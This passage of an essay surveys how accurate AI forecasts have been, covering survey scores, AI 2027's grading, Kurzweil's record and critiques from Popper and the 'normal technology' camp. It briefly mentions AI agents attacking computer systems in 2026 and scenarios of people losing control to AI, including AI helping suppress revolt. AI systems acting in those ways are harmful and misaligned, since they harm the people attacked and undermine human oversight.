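|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software bugs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
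| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The crowd predicted benchmark scores well, except on Cybench. Some entrants had guessed that AI companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny, but the companies published them anyway. The revenue forecasts were much further off. The starting figure was out of date, but that explains only part of the error, since entrants who tripled the true figure of about $6.4 billion would still have forecast only $19.2 billion. The public also paid far less attention to AI than entrants expected.

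The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median entrant gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and OpenAI raised all three. Those forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, though three questions are far too few to judge forecasting accuracy. A fourth question, on persuasion, cannot be scored because OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025.

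Entrants who expected AI to match workers at everything by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later, so a year of results couldn't show which group's longer forecast was right. This is partly because people can agree on how benchmark scores will change but disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away. Someone who holds that view may still expect scores to climb quickly.

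Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third, wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts had been somewhat too high for benchmarks and much too low for revenue. She notes that this is the opposite of the conventional wisdom.

The annual State of AI Report has a longer series of year-ahead predictions. Its editors have graded 69 that they made from 2018 to 2025, and count 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The 48% hit rate is hard to interpret because they gave no probabilities, and the same rate would be much more impressive for unlikely events than for likely ones.

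### Three years ahead

From June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They forecast threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, along with nearer-term events that would show how accurate their forecasts were. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

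On those 38 questions, superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were almost equally accurate, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, though even the median didn't clearly beat the trend rule.

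Both groups did badly on AI. These are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

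If we score the Olympiad forecasts as simple yes-or-no answers, the superforecasters get 0.95 and the experts 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible.

General caution about technology can't fully explain these errors, because the same forecasters expected too much of green technology. The median superforecaster predicted that machines would be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The four AI results are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they all depended on the same rapid improvement in language models. Anyone who failed to foresee that improvement would have got all four wrong.

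### Forecasts that AI overtook

The Forecasting Research Institute's later panel, LEAP, also underestimated AI after three more years of progress. In late 2025, the median expert forecast that the best AI would solve 14% of the hard problems on a programming benchmark called LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 figure soon after the survey closed. But the set had only 15 problems, as a commenter on the post pointed out, and GPT-5.2 solved five, about three more than the median forecast for 2026.

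In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours and sits on the panel, scored several groups' predictions about AI. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI most, and experts somewhat less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took six to 18. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd also reports his own errors, such as forecasting that AI would score 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, when it reached 94% in September 2026. However, most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output and employment.

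The most striking case involves the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that in August and September 2025 the LEAP experts put the chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, at 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A year later, on 8 September 2026, OpenAI published its agents' solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*. In November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196*.

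Yet the forecast for 2027 will almost certainly count as correct. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay institute says so, which can't happen until at least two years after publication in a suitable journal and general acceptance by mathematicians. For a proof published in autumn 2026, that means late 2028 at the earliest. The only earlier prize took more than seven years. With a similar wait, even the 2030 question would resolve as "no", and the median expert would receive an excellent Brier score of 0.04 despite underestimating AI.

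Dan Mayland, the superforecaster whom the institute interviewed, noticed the two-year rule and gave a 2% chance for 2027 but 40% for 2030. The other panelists' median for 2027 was 10%, which suggests that many of them missed the rule or thought it might not matter. The panel's numbers therefore mix beliefs about mathematics with beliefs about the rule, and the two can't be separated. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, 17 people answered a differently worded question, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), which requires an AI to work independently but asks only for a peer-reviewed proof. Their median date was December 2035.

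Panelists who gave high probabilities often cited Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was a year or a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Those who gave low probabilities tended to ignore such statements or dismiss them as corporate talk. A rival company produced the first solution 20 months later. Carissa Véliz's advice to distrust executives' predictions would have misled people in this case.

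AI systems have become good at short-range forecasting. On Metaculus questions from May to August 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question, which Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* treats as a tie. A year earlier the gap was 20 points. Cheap forecasts of this quality could help a government that wants to know what will happen next quarter, but nobody has tested these systems on questions that take ten years to settle.

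### How *AI 2027* has done so far

Most forecasters publish a few numbers, but the AI Futures Project published a whole story, which gives people much more to check. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the speed of real events with their speed in the story. If a quantity doubles in six months in the story but takes a year in reality, reality is moving at 50% of the story's pace. Overall, the group put the pace at about 65%.

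That figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. The group averaged within categories first, because seven of its 15 numerical predictions were about computing power and would otherwise have dominated. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%, and their median is 84%. One prediction has two grades because the group's published graph of the length of coding tasks AI could handle contained an error. Progress ran at 66% of the pace of the published curve and 104% of the pace of the corrected one.

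Some of the other details in AI 2027 have held up well. It predicted that the AI agents of 2025 would impress people in demonstrations but often fail in practice. It also predicted that its stand-in for OpenAI would be bringing in $18 billion a year, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. It was less accurate in putting the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, as its authors now think the gap was two months at most. They admit that part of the story was already true when they published it.

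By August 2026 the group put the pace of progress at roughly 70% to 90% of the story's. At 75%, something that happens 20 months into the story would take about 27 months in reality. Faster progress doesn't account for all of the rise from 65%, because the group had dropped some older predictions from the count, including benchmark forecasts for mid-2025, when AI had fallen well short of the story on SWE-bench.

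The clearest misses in the 2026 chapters concern people's decisions. In the story, the Chinese government merges its companies' AI work and makes computing power a priority. As far as the authors could tell in August, it had done neither. They were closer on how far Chinese models trailed American ones. The gap was six months in the story and about four by one index. They also expected the public to care much more about AI than one survey suggests, although they now think they may have chosen a poor measure. The AI Digest's entrants made the same mistake, so people who follow AI closely may tend to overestimate how much everyone else thinks about it.

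The comparison shifted again in November. In a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, Eli Lifland wrote that if METR was right about Anthropic, AI was speeding up research five months ahead of the story's schedule.

The authors graded their own predictions. They chose which ones to count and how to measure and weigh them, and they had an incentive to be generous. But they published every numerical prediction with its result, so anyone can recalculate the score. Outsiders disagree about how accurate the scenario has been. Todd repeats the figure of 70% to 90% and calls the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts of the period, while Naam thinks real work inside AI companies is falling further behind it.

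Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* predicted AGI by 2027. An outside scorecard on the Effective Altruism Forum, also titled *Situational Awareness* (2026), rates three of the essay's main predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. The prediction rated wrong was that freely available models would fade.

### How the authors' dates have moved

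The AI Futures Project has also published a history of when Daniel Kokotajlo and Lifland expected AGI, which it defines as a Top-Expert-Dominating AI. The last row follows from the group's statement that both medians that spring moved earlier by about a year and a half.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | not known |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
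| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | mid-2029 | mid-2033 |

In November 2026 the group's forecasts moved to earlier dates again. The oldest entries are rough. Kokotajlo's 2070, for example, was reconstructed from a 30% chance he once gave for 2040.

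Forecasts should change with new evidence, but a good forecaster shouldn't be able to predict the direction of her next change. If she could, she should make the change now. Lifland's median moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, counting an intermediate forecast of 2035 in mid-2024. If each move had been equally likely to go either way, five moves in the same direction would happen about one time in 16. So he may have been reacting too slowly, and he has said that he used to discount early dates because he thought the people who hold them are a biased sample. After that, both men moved later and then earlier again, which looks more like a response to mixed news.

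None of the median dates in the table has arrived yet, and the earliest is 2027. Neither man has a track record on the question people most want him to answer.

### Predictions over decades

Some predictions of human-level AI are old enough to check. In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Every prediction whose date had passed by then was wrong. More than a third put the event 15 to 25 years after the prediction, regardless of when it was made. A date about 20 years away is convenient because it is soon enough to interest people but far enough off that few will remember to check.

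Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predicted dates were much like those of non-experts. In 2016 Katja Grace found that this result came from a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The clustering of predictions around 15 to 25 years away is still a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show that any particular date is wrong. Someone who gave that answer in 2012 was predicting human-level AI between 2027 and 2037, which many forecasters now consider about right.

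Ray Kurzweil's predictions have had more graders than most. By his own count, 86% of his 147 predictions for 2009 were correct or essentially correct. Armstrong asked volunteers to judge 172 statements about 2009 in Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), and they rated a little over 40% as true or weakly true. When volunteers judged 105 of the book's statements about 2019, they rated only about a quarter as true or weakly true and roughly half as plainly false. The engineer Dan Luu graded Kurzweil more strictly in 2022 and put his accuracy at 7%. The scores range from 86% to 7% depending largely on who did the grading, which is a good reason to want outsiders to grade *AI 2027*. The drop between 2009 and 2019 is more informative, because both sets of predictions come from the same book and Kurzweil did much worse at 20 years than at ten.

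Still, the book predicted that machines would match human intelligence by about 2029. That seemed far-fetched in 1999, but some careful forecasters now think it a little late, so the main date may prove close even if most of the details were wrong.

In 2020 Cotra estimated how much computing power AGI might need, using comparisons such as the human brain, and how quickly companies would get it. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits her with foreseeing that computing power would drive the AI boom, but says that her headline date, in the 2050s, no longer seems plausible. An error in the assumed growth rate can shift a forecast by years. Suppose AGI needs a trillion times as much effective computing power as today's AI (an invented figure). If the supply grows fourfold a year, reaching that level takes 20 years. If it grows tenfold a year, it takes 12.

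Philip Tetlock has the best data on forecasting accuracy outside AI. Beginning in the 1980s, he collected forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics, and found that their accuracy fell towards chance three to five years out. In 2023 he and his colleagues published results from an easier test, in which experts had predicted in 1988 and 1997 how slow-changing conditions would develop over 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders, where accuracy also fell faster with time. So forecasting over 25 years is possible for some questions, and it seems to work best where expertise already helps over five years.

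It is doubtful that the arrival of AGI is one of those questions. Nuclear weapons spread slowly, and a specialist can name in advance most of the countries likely to acquire them. AI has been changing quickly, and in 2022 experts were only modestly better than superforecasters at predicting it.

*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), by Luke Muehlhauser of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, examines forecasts of ten years or more on all kinds of subjects. Its main finding is that past exercises teach us little about how accurate such forecasts are. Forecasters usually worded their predictions too vaguely to judge and seldom attached probabilities, and readers have no simple rule to compare the predictions with. Because hardly anyone has tested long-range forecasting properly, Muehlhauser could not conclude that it fails.

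One of the better tests uses a 1967 book in which Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by 2000. In 2002, a panel organized by Richard Albright judged that fewer than half had arrived in time, but that about 80% of those in computing and communications had. Kahn and Wiener may have done better in those fields because the price of computing fell so steadily for so long. That gives some support to AI forecasts that extrapolate from computing power, at least until something interrupts the trend.

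### The answer depends on the question

Some apparent disagreement about AI comes from how surveys word their questions. The AI Impacts survey of 2023 asked researchers the same question about human-level AI in two ways. Those who had to name the year by which it was 50% likely put it 17 years away, while those who had to give its probability by certain fixed years gave answers that imply a wait of 34 years. The survey also found a larger gap, of 69 years, between the dates for "all tasks" and "all occupations", though the instructions for those two questions differed as well.

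Forecasts of rare events are even less reliable. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025) cites a 2023 survey on human extinction by 2100. People who answered with a percentage gave a median of 5%. People who answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing examples such as the odds of a lightning strike, gave a median of 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. Both the format and the examples changed, so we can't say which mattered more. Either way, a single survey figure for the chance of extinction deserves very little trust.

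Bouchard's main complaint was about how the institute reported a LEAP result. The institute had described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, then asked its experts what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose each description as the best match. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute announced as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But an expert could answer 23% either because she is sure that 23% of the panel will pick "rapid" or because she thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so obviously rapid that everyone picks it. Only in the second case is her answer the chance of rapid progress. Bouchard compares it to an election, where a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean that she has a 55% chance of winning.

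Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the study, replied that asking about other panelists' views let the Forecasting Research Institute reward people for accuracy, since nobody can objectively measure whether progress was "rapid". He defended calling the results probabilities but agreed that the report should say "best matching". Bouchard and a blogger called titotal continued to object. By 2 December 2025, within three weeks of the first complaint, the institute had corrected the error in the report, which now says the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* show that it was corrected in the same way. The white paper by Tetlock and Karger (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, relies mostly on other kinds of question, which the error didn't affect.

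Bouchard also objected that even the "slow" scenario described something close to AGI, which might have led people to expect too much. The evidence since then is mixed. In the slow scenario, scientific breakthroughs in 2030 still come almost entirely from humans, but AI had already passed that level in mathematics by autumn 2026. The scenario also includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher, which may well arrive later than 2030.

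### From a year to a decade

The Forecasting Research Institute compared how accurate participants in its 2022 tournament had been over three years, based on the 38 settled questions, with their estimates of various catastrophic risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero. The most accurate forecasters were about as worried as the least accurate, so their record can't be used to choose between the optimists and the pessimists about the rest of the century.

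A good short-range record shows that a forecaster reads the terms of a question, gives honest probabilities and notices when she is wrong. Her view of the next year or two deserves more weight than most people's. If she gives a wide range of dates for AGI, it probably reflects real uncertainty. But she has had hundreds of chances to learn from questions that settle within months, and perhaps none to learn from a 20-year forecast.

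Moving AI forecasts earlier to correct for the errors of recent years may be sensible for a benchmark score next year, but it is riskier for AGI, because the usual error has changed direction before. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Someone who had learned from his mistake and the many like it in Armstrong and Sotala's collection would have expected forecasters to predict progress too early again, but in the 2020s most of them predicted it too late.

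The next large batch of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and the experts gave it 9%.

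## Objections to predicting AI decades ahead

Some critics think that even a perfect three-year forecasting record would be little evidence that someone can predict the next thirty years. They argue that knowledge, economies and societies change in ways that even the most skilled forecaster cannot foresee.

### Popper's argument from future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper opposed thinkers, Marxists above all, who claimed to know where history was heading. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) he argued roughly as follows:

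1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict scientifically what people will know in the future.
3. So nobody can predict the course of history scientifically.

The reason for the second premise is that anyone who could fully describe a 2050 discovery today would already have made it. This seems to apply well to AI, since building AGI may require methods that nobody has thought of yet.

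Popper's argument rules out certainty about the course of history, but it still allows probability estimates. Forecasters can reply that they don't need to know what a discovery will be to estimate when someone will make it. For example, a bookmaker could offer odds on a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, without any idea how the proof would go.

Forecasters still have to base their odds on something, and experts on a problem may not know how long it will take to solve. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who said in March 2026 that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would almost certainly need a new type of mathematics or a new link between distant fields. In October he thought nobody could expect a proof before 2050, according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment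 for mathematics*. Levent Alpöge and Claude had a proof in November. Tao understood the problem about as well as anyone and knew that AI had recently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, but he was wrong by more than two decades.

This wrong forecast supports Zvi Mowshowitz's warning in *AI #197* that AI will gain abilities in ways people were not considering. Forecasters can't assign probabilities to events they haven't thought of. But one wrong forecast doesn't show that such estimates are worthless, and forecasters can also make the same mistake in the other direction.

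Popper also argued that forecasters confuse trends with laws. A trend, unlike a law, lasts only as long as the conditions behind it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, he thought scientific predictions usually have the form "if X happens, Y will happen". Astronomers can predict the date of an eclipse without such a condition because the solar system is isolated and keeps repeating the same motions, but human society is neither isolated nor repetitive.

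Careful AI forecasters already make conditional predictions. In *AI #195*, Mowshowitz wrote that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year "if trends continue and we don't slow down", but also that they might not. Popper would probably accept the condition about slowing down, but he would ask why anyone should expect the trends to continue.

A forecaster could answer Popper by estimating how likely a trend is to end. If she thinks there is a 5% chance each year that something will stop AI's current rate of progress, the trend has a 90% chance of lasting two years and a 36% chance of lasting twenty. But nobody can measure that yearly chance. The trend has a 67% chance of lasting twenty years if the yearly chance is 2%, and a 12% chance if it is 10%. Over two years, the same range of guesses gives 81% to 96%. Popper's logic therefore doesn't rule out probabilistic forecasts,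 but over decades they depend heavily on a number that the forecaster has mostly guessed.

Popper's argument itself relies on a trend, since it works only if knowledge keeps influencing history as it has in the past. He accepted that trends can be useful in practice. His argument also doesn't support the assumption that AGI is far away, because that too is a prediction about what researchers won't discover.

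### A dispute about history

Fisher and Severini think the debate over AI's long-run future is mostly about history and how technology changes, and that technical knowledge can't settle it. Fisher and Severini divide the participants into "transformationalists", who expect AGI to transform society before long, and "skeptics", who doubt it. Each camp has a strong and a weak version:

| | Weak version | Strong version |
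|---|---|---|
| **Transformationalists** | Transformation is likely (Nick Bostrom) | Transformation is inevitable (Vernor Vinge, Ray Kurzweil) |
| **Skeptics** | Long-range forecasts are possible, but transformationalists use the wrong models (Theodore Modis) | Nobody can usefully forecast that far ahead (Margaret Boden) |

Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, wrote in 1983 that nobody could yet predict how superhuman machines would come about. He called this "not important" because he was surer of the result than of the method. The historian Henry Adams was similarly confident in 1909. He noticed that coal output doubled regularly, extended the pattern to human thought, and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

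Fisher and Severini say three questions divide the camps:

- Can a machine be truly intelligent, and could we tell if it were?
- How far ahead can anyone sensibly make predictions about technology?
- Will progress speed up, stay steady or stall?

They are right that everyone in the debate assumes answers to the last two questions. The question about true intelligence matters less than they suggest, because a machine that does a scientist's work would have much the same effect on the economy whether or not it was truly intelligent.

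Evidence can also settle more than they allow. Daron Acemoglu, another of their strong skeptics, argued in 2024 that AI which learns from human behaviour would not outperform humans. The mathematical proofs of 2026 refute this, at least for problems where a computer can check the answer. METR's finding that Anthropic's models had begun to improve faster is also evidence on whether progress speeds up, though it covers only one year.

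Fisher and Severini's doubts about expert surveys are more persuasive. When Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that human-level AI was likely by the middle of the century, he relied on surveys instead of Kurzweil's theory of history. But about 68% of the respondents to one survey came from conferences that its organisers had run, and only 31% of those invited replied. Many respondents may already have accepted ideas like Kurzweil's. The later AI Impacts surveys avoid much of this problem by inviting everyone who published at the main AI conferences, though researchers interested in the subject may still be more likely to answer.

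The paper's most important claim about human choice is that belief in a coming transformation intensifies the race to build AGI. Companies and governments that think AGI is inevitable want to get there first, and if it does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. This is plausible, and Vinge made the same point in 1993, but the paper doesn't measure how much difference belief makes. Forecasters can reply that belief in near-term AGI also produced the calls for a slowdown in 2026. Admitting uncertainty might not slow the race much either, since a company that sees only a 20% chance of AGI by 2030 may still fear that a rival will build it.

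### Exponential curves and S-curves

Kurzweil and the physicist Modis agree on much of the data but disagree about what comes next. Modis's research supplied much of the data for Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*. Modis thinks anything that grows under competition eventually reaches a limit, so its growth follows an S-curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. Kurzweil expects a steeper S-curve to follow each one.

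The two views are hard to tell apart early on because an S-curve begins almost exactly like an exponential one. In this made-up example, some measure of AI ability starts at 1 and at first doubles every year:

| Year | No limit | Limit of 100,000 | Limit of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 32 | 31 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,014 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | about 24,700 | 970 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 91,300 | 999 |

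After five years the curves differ by about 3% at most, which ordinary errors of measurement would hide. After twenty, the highest figure is about 1,000 times the lowest. The formula for the limited curves is

ability after *t* years = limit ÷ (1 + (limit − 1) × 2^(−*t*)).

While ability is far below the limit, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters and the result is close to 2^*t*. So it is hard to estimate the limit from the data until growth has begun to slow.

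Modis himself had trouble estimating where an S-curve would level off. In 2005 he fitted one to the spread of the internet and expected use to plateau at about 72% of people, though he said the figure was only notional. In the United States, use is now around 92%. This limit was fairly easy to estimate because a share of the population can't exceed 100%, whereas nobody knows of a similar upper bound on what AI can do.

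The existence of a limit also matters less than its height. Suppose AGI requires a level of 2,000 in the example. AI gets there in about 11 years with either no limit or a limit of 100,000, but never gets there with a limit of 1,000. So we can't predict whether AI will reach AGI just from the fact that nothing grows forever.

Skeptics have better evidence when they can point to something that is already slowing progress. Fisher and Severini cite a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that research productivity may be halving about every 13 years. Keeping progress steady would then require about 5.5% more research effort each year. Transformationalists can answer that AI might supply far more effort, since companies can run many copies of a model. The two sides mostly disagree about whether that extra effort would outpace the growing difficulty of research,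 and fitting a curve to past progress can't settle this.

### AI as a normal technology

Even a forecaster who correctly predicts when AGI arrives could be wrong about when it changes most people's lives. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the gap could be decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can control and that it will spread through society at the pace of earlier inventions. They count even electricity and the internet as normal, so a normal technology can still be important.

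In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan described four stages:

1. Researchers improve what models can do.
2. Companies build products from them, such as coding agents.
3. Early users learn how to work with the products.
4. Organisations, training and laws change to suit the technology.

He thinks the last stage takes decades and has hardly begun, even in software. Factory owners first tried replacing their central steam engines with electric power, which didn't work well. They took about 40 years to learn that electricity could go wherever it was needed, and to rearrange factories around the assembly line.

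If this is right, knowing when AI will gain certain abilities helps little in predicting when its effects will arrive. Suppose AGI arrives in either 2028 or 2033, and adaptation then takes between 10 and 40 years. The main economic effects would arrive between 2038 and 2073. The disagreement about when AGI arrives accounts for only five of the 35 years in that range.

Unreliability is one cause of the delay. A benchmark score of 70% could mean that an agent always succeeds at the same 70% of tasks, or that it may fail at any task three times in ten. A business can use the first agent for those tasks, but can hardly trust the second with anything important. Narayanan's team found that over roughly two years, the accuracy of leading models rose sharply while their reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points.

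Forecasters can answer that AI can have some effects before society adapts to it. For example, no company had to reorganise before OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems in 2026. AI companies can also adopt their own tools quickly. Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, argues in *Import AI 458* that an AI able to develop its own successor would utterly transform the economy.

Narayanan accepts that his framework holds "unless and until" there is some break with the past, such as recursive self-improvement, but he doubts that self-improvement alone would be such a break. He notes that the term could cover anything from automatically testing small changes to replacing all the world's AI researchers. Even a superintelligence looking for a cure for cancer would need clinical trials, which can take 10 to 15 years and thousands of patients. This is a good argument about medicine, but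 it is weaker for software, finance or hacking, where a system can test its ideas on computers.

### How the normal-technology thesis fared in 2026

Narayanan also said in July that language models seemed nowhere near the "Eureka moments" in which scientists connect unrelated fields. In March, Tao had described a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as likely to need such a connection, and AI helped produce a proof four months after the lecture. But the proof is 17 million lines of code, and mathematicians are still working out what is in it. Tao said they had so far learned "almost nothing mathematically" from how it was done.

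The proof therefore weakens Narayanan's claim about creativity more than his claim about adoption. He had said that AI does best when a computer can check the answer, as it can with a proof. Understanding AI points out that models might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan have not abandoned the thesis. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they still expected slow human and organisational change to limit AI's effects more than any lack of ability. The paper came out on 10 November, after the Navier–Stokes result but ten days before the Riemann proof. They were also setting up a research organisation to study, among other things, how likely recursive self-improvement is and how fast AI spreads, so they treat both as open questions. The historian Lee Vinsel agrees with them about adoption, writing in *GenAI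 as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026) that people are taking up generative AI in the most normal way imaginable.

Critics think Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on a hidden assumption. The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, says the only basic disagreement left is whether AI will become better than people at everything they can do. If it does, AI could manage other AIs, and companies wouldn't have to wait for human managers to reorganise. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that governments and firms can decide not to hand over that control. So this part of their thesis is both a forecast and a hope about human choice, which they acknowledge by calling it a description, a prediction and a prescription.

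Other critics dislike the label "normal technology." The writer Yascha Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, told Narayanan that something on the scale of electricity still feels pretty abnormal. But Mounk also recalled someone in Silicon Valley telling him in 2017 that robots would be building skyscrapers in a nearby field within 18 months, a prediction that failed. Audrey Watters (2026) sides with opponents of AI in education and rejects the term in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*. A critic on LessWrong, in *ai is not normal technology*, suspects the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true, which may explain its popularity but isn't evidence against its thesis.

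It is less clear what would prove Narayanan and Kapoor wrong. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they warned readers not to change their view of AI's course because of one disappointing model. By the same standard, one brilliant proof shouldn't change it either. According to a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *is ai as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan said he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. This test is useful because it has a deadline, though people could argue for a long time about what counts as "fairly general".

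### Scenarios without resistance

Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to slow AI down, largely because institutions move slowly. The philosopher Petr Jedlička thinks people may also resist it. He examines two 2025 accounts of gradual catastrophe. Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes smaller harms, such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption, building up until society collapses. Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose influence over the economy, culture and government as AI replaces them in one role after another.

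Jedlička objects that in both accounts the harms reinforce one another while almost nobody pushes back. Past upheavals usually met more resistance. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters had already gone on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled, so they may organise better than the machine-breakers did.

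He expects other people to defend AI. Workers whose jobs depend on it would have reason to support it, and people attached to AI companions might too. Europe, China and the United States also have different laws and welfare systems, so the same model could cause riots in one place and little trouble in another. He therefore wants forecasters to describe branching paths instead of a single path to disaster.

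His main new idea is the "social singularity", a point at which people's reactions to the AI they expect become strong enough to redirect its development. It could come before any superintelligence exists, and might prevent one. It is a much larger version of a self-defeating forecast. The events of 2026 don't clearly qualify, because a few voluntary delays fall far short of redirecting AI development.

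Forecasters have several answers to this objection. The machine-breakers lost, and Jedlička concedes that their direct impact was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues considered revolt but assumed that AI would help the authorities suppress it. *AI 2027* includes conflict between the United States and China, and Jedlička gives it some credit for this. Forecasters who assume no slowdown have also left resistance out on purpose, and readers can adjust those forecasts to include it.

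Human choice is hard to add back into a forecast. Jedlička admits that he offers no systematic procedure for building scenarios, and that even the people taking part in revolutions often fail to see them coming. His objection gives forecasters a good reason to widen their ranges, but no way to work out how far or in which direction. A frightened public might force governments to stop AI, or a failed revolt against AI might leave AI's supporters stronger than before.

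### Planning without a reliable date

Governments have to act even if all these objections are right. Doing nothing until the date is clear is also a bet, because it works well only if AGI is far off.

Careful forecasters already give a range of dates, which is a fair response to Popper as long as it includes some chance that AGI never arrives. The range is useful only if people take its early end seriously. A 10% chance of AGI within two years justifies an emergency plan, just as a small chance of fire justifies a fire alarm.

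Scenarios help planners think about conflict, which a range of forecast dates leaves out. Planners should write several, including some in which voters revolt or a treaty collapses. But people easily mistake a detailed story for a likely one. If a scenario depends on ten independent events, each 80% likely, it has only about an 11% chance of coming true.

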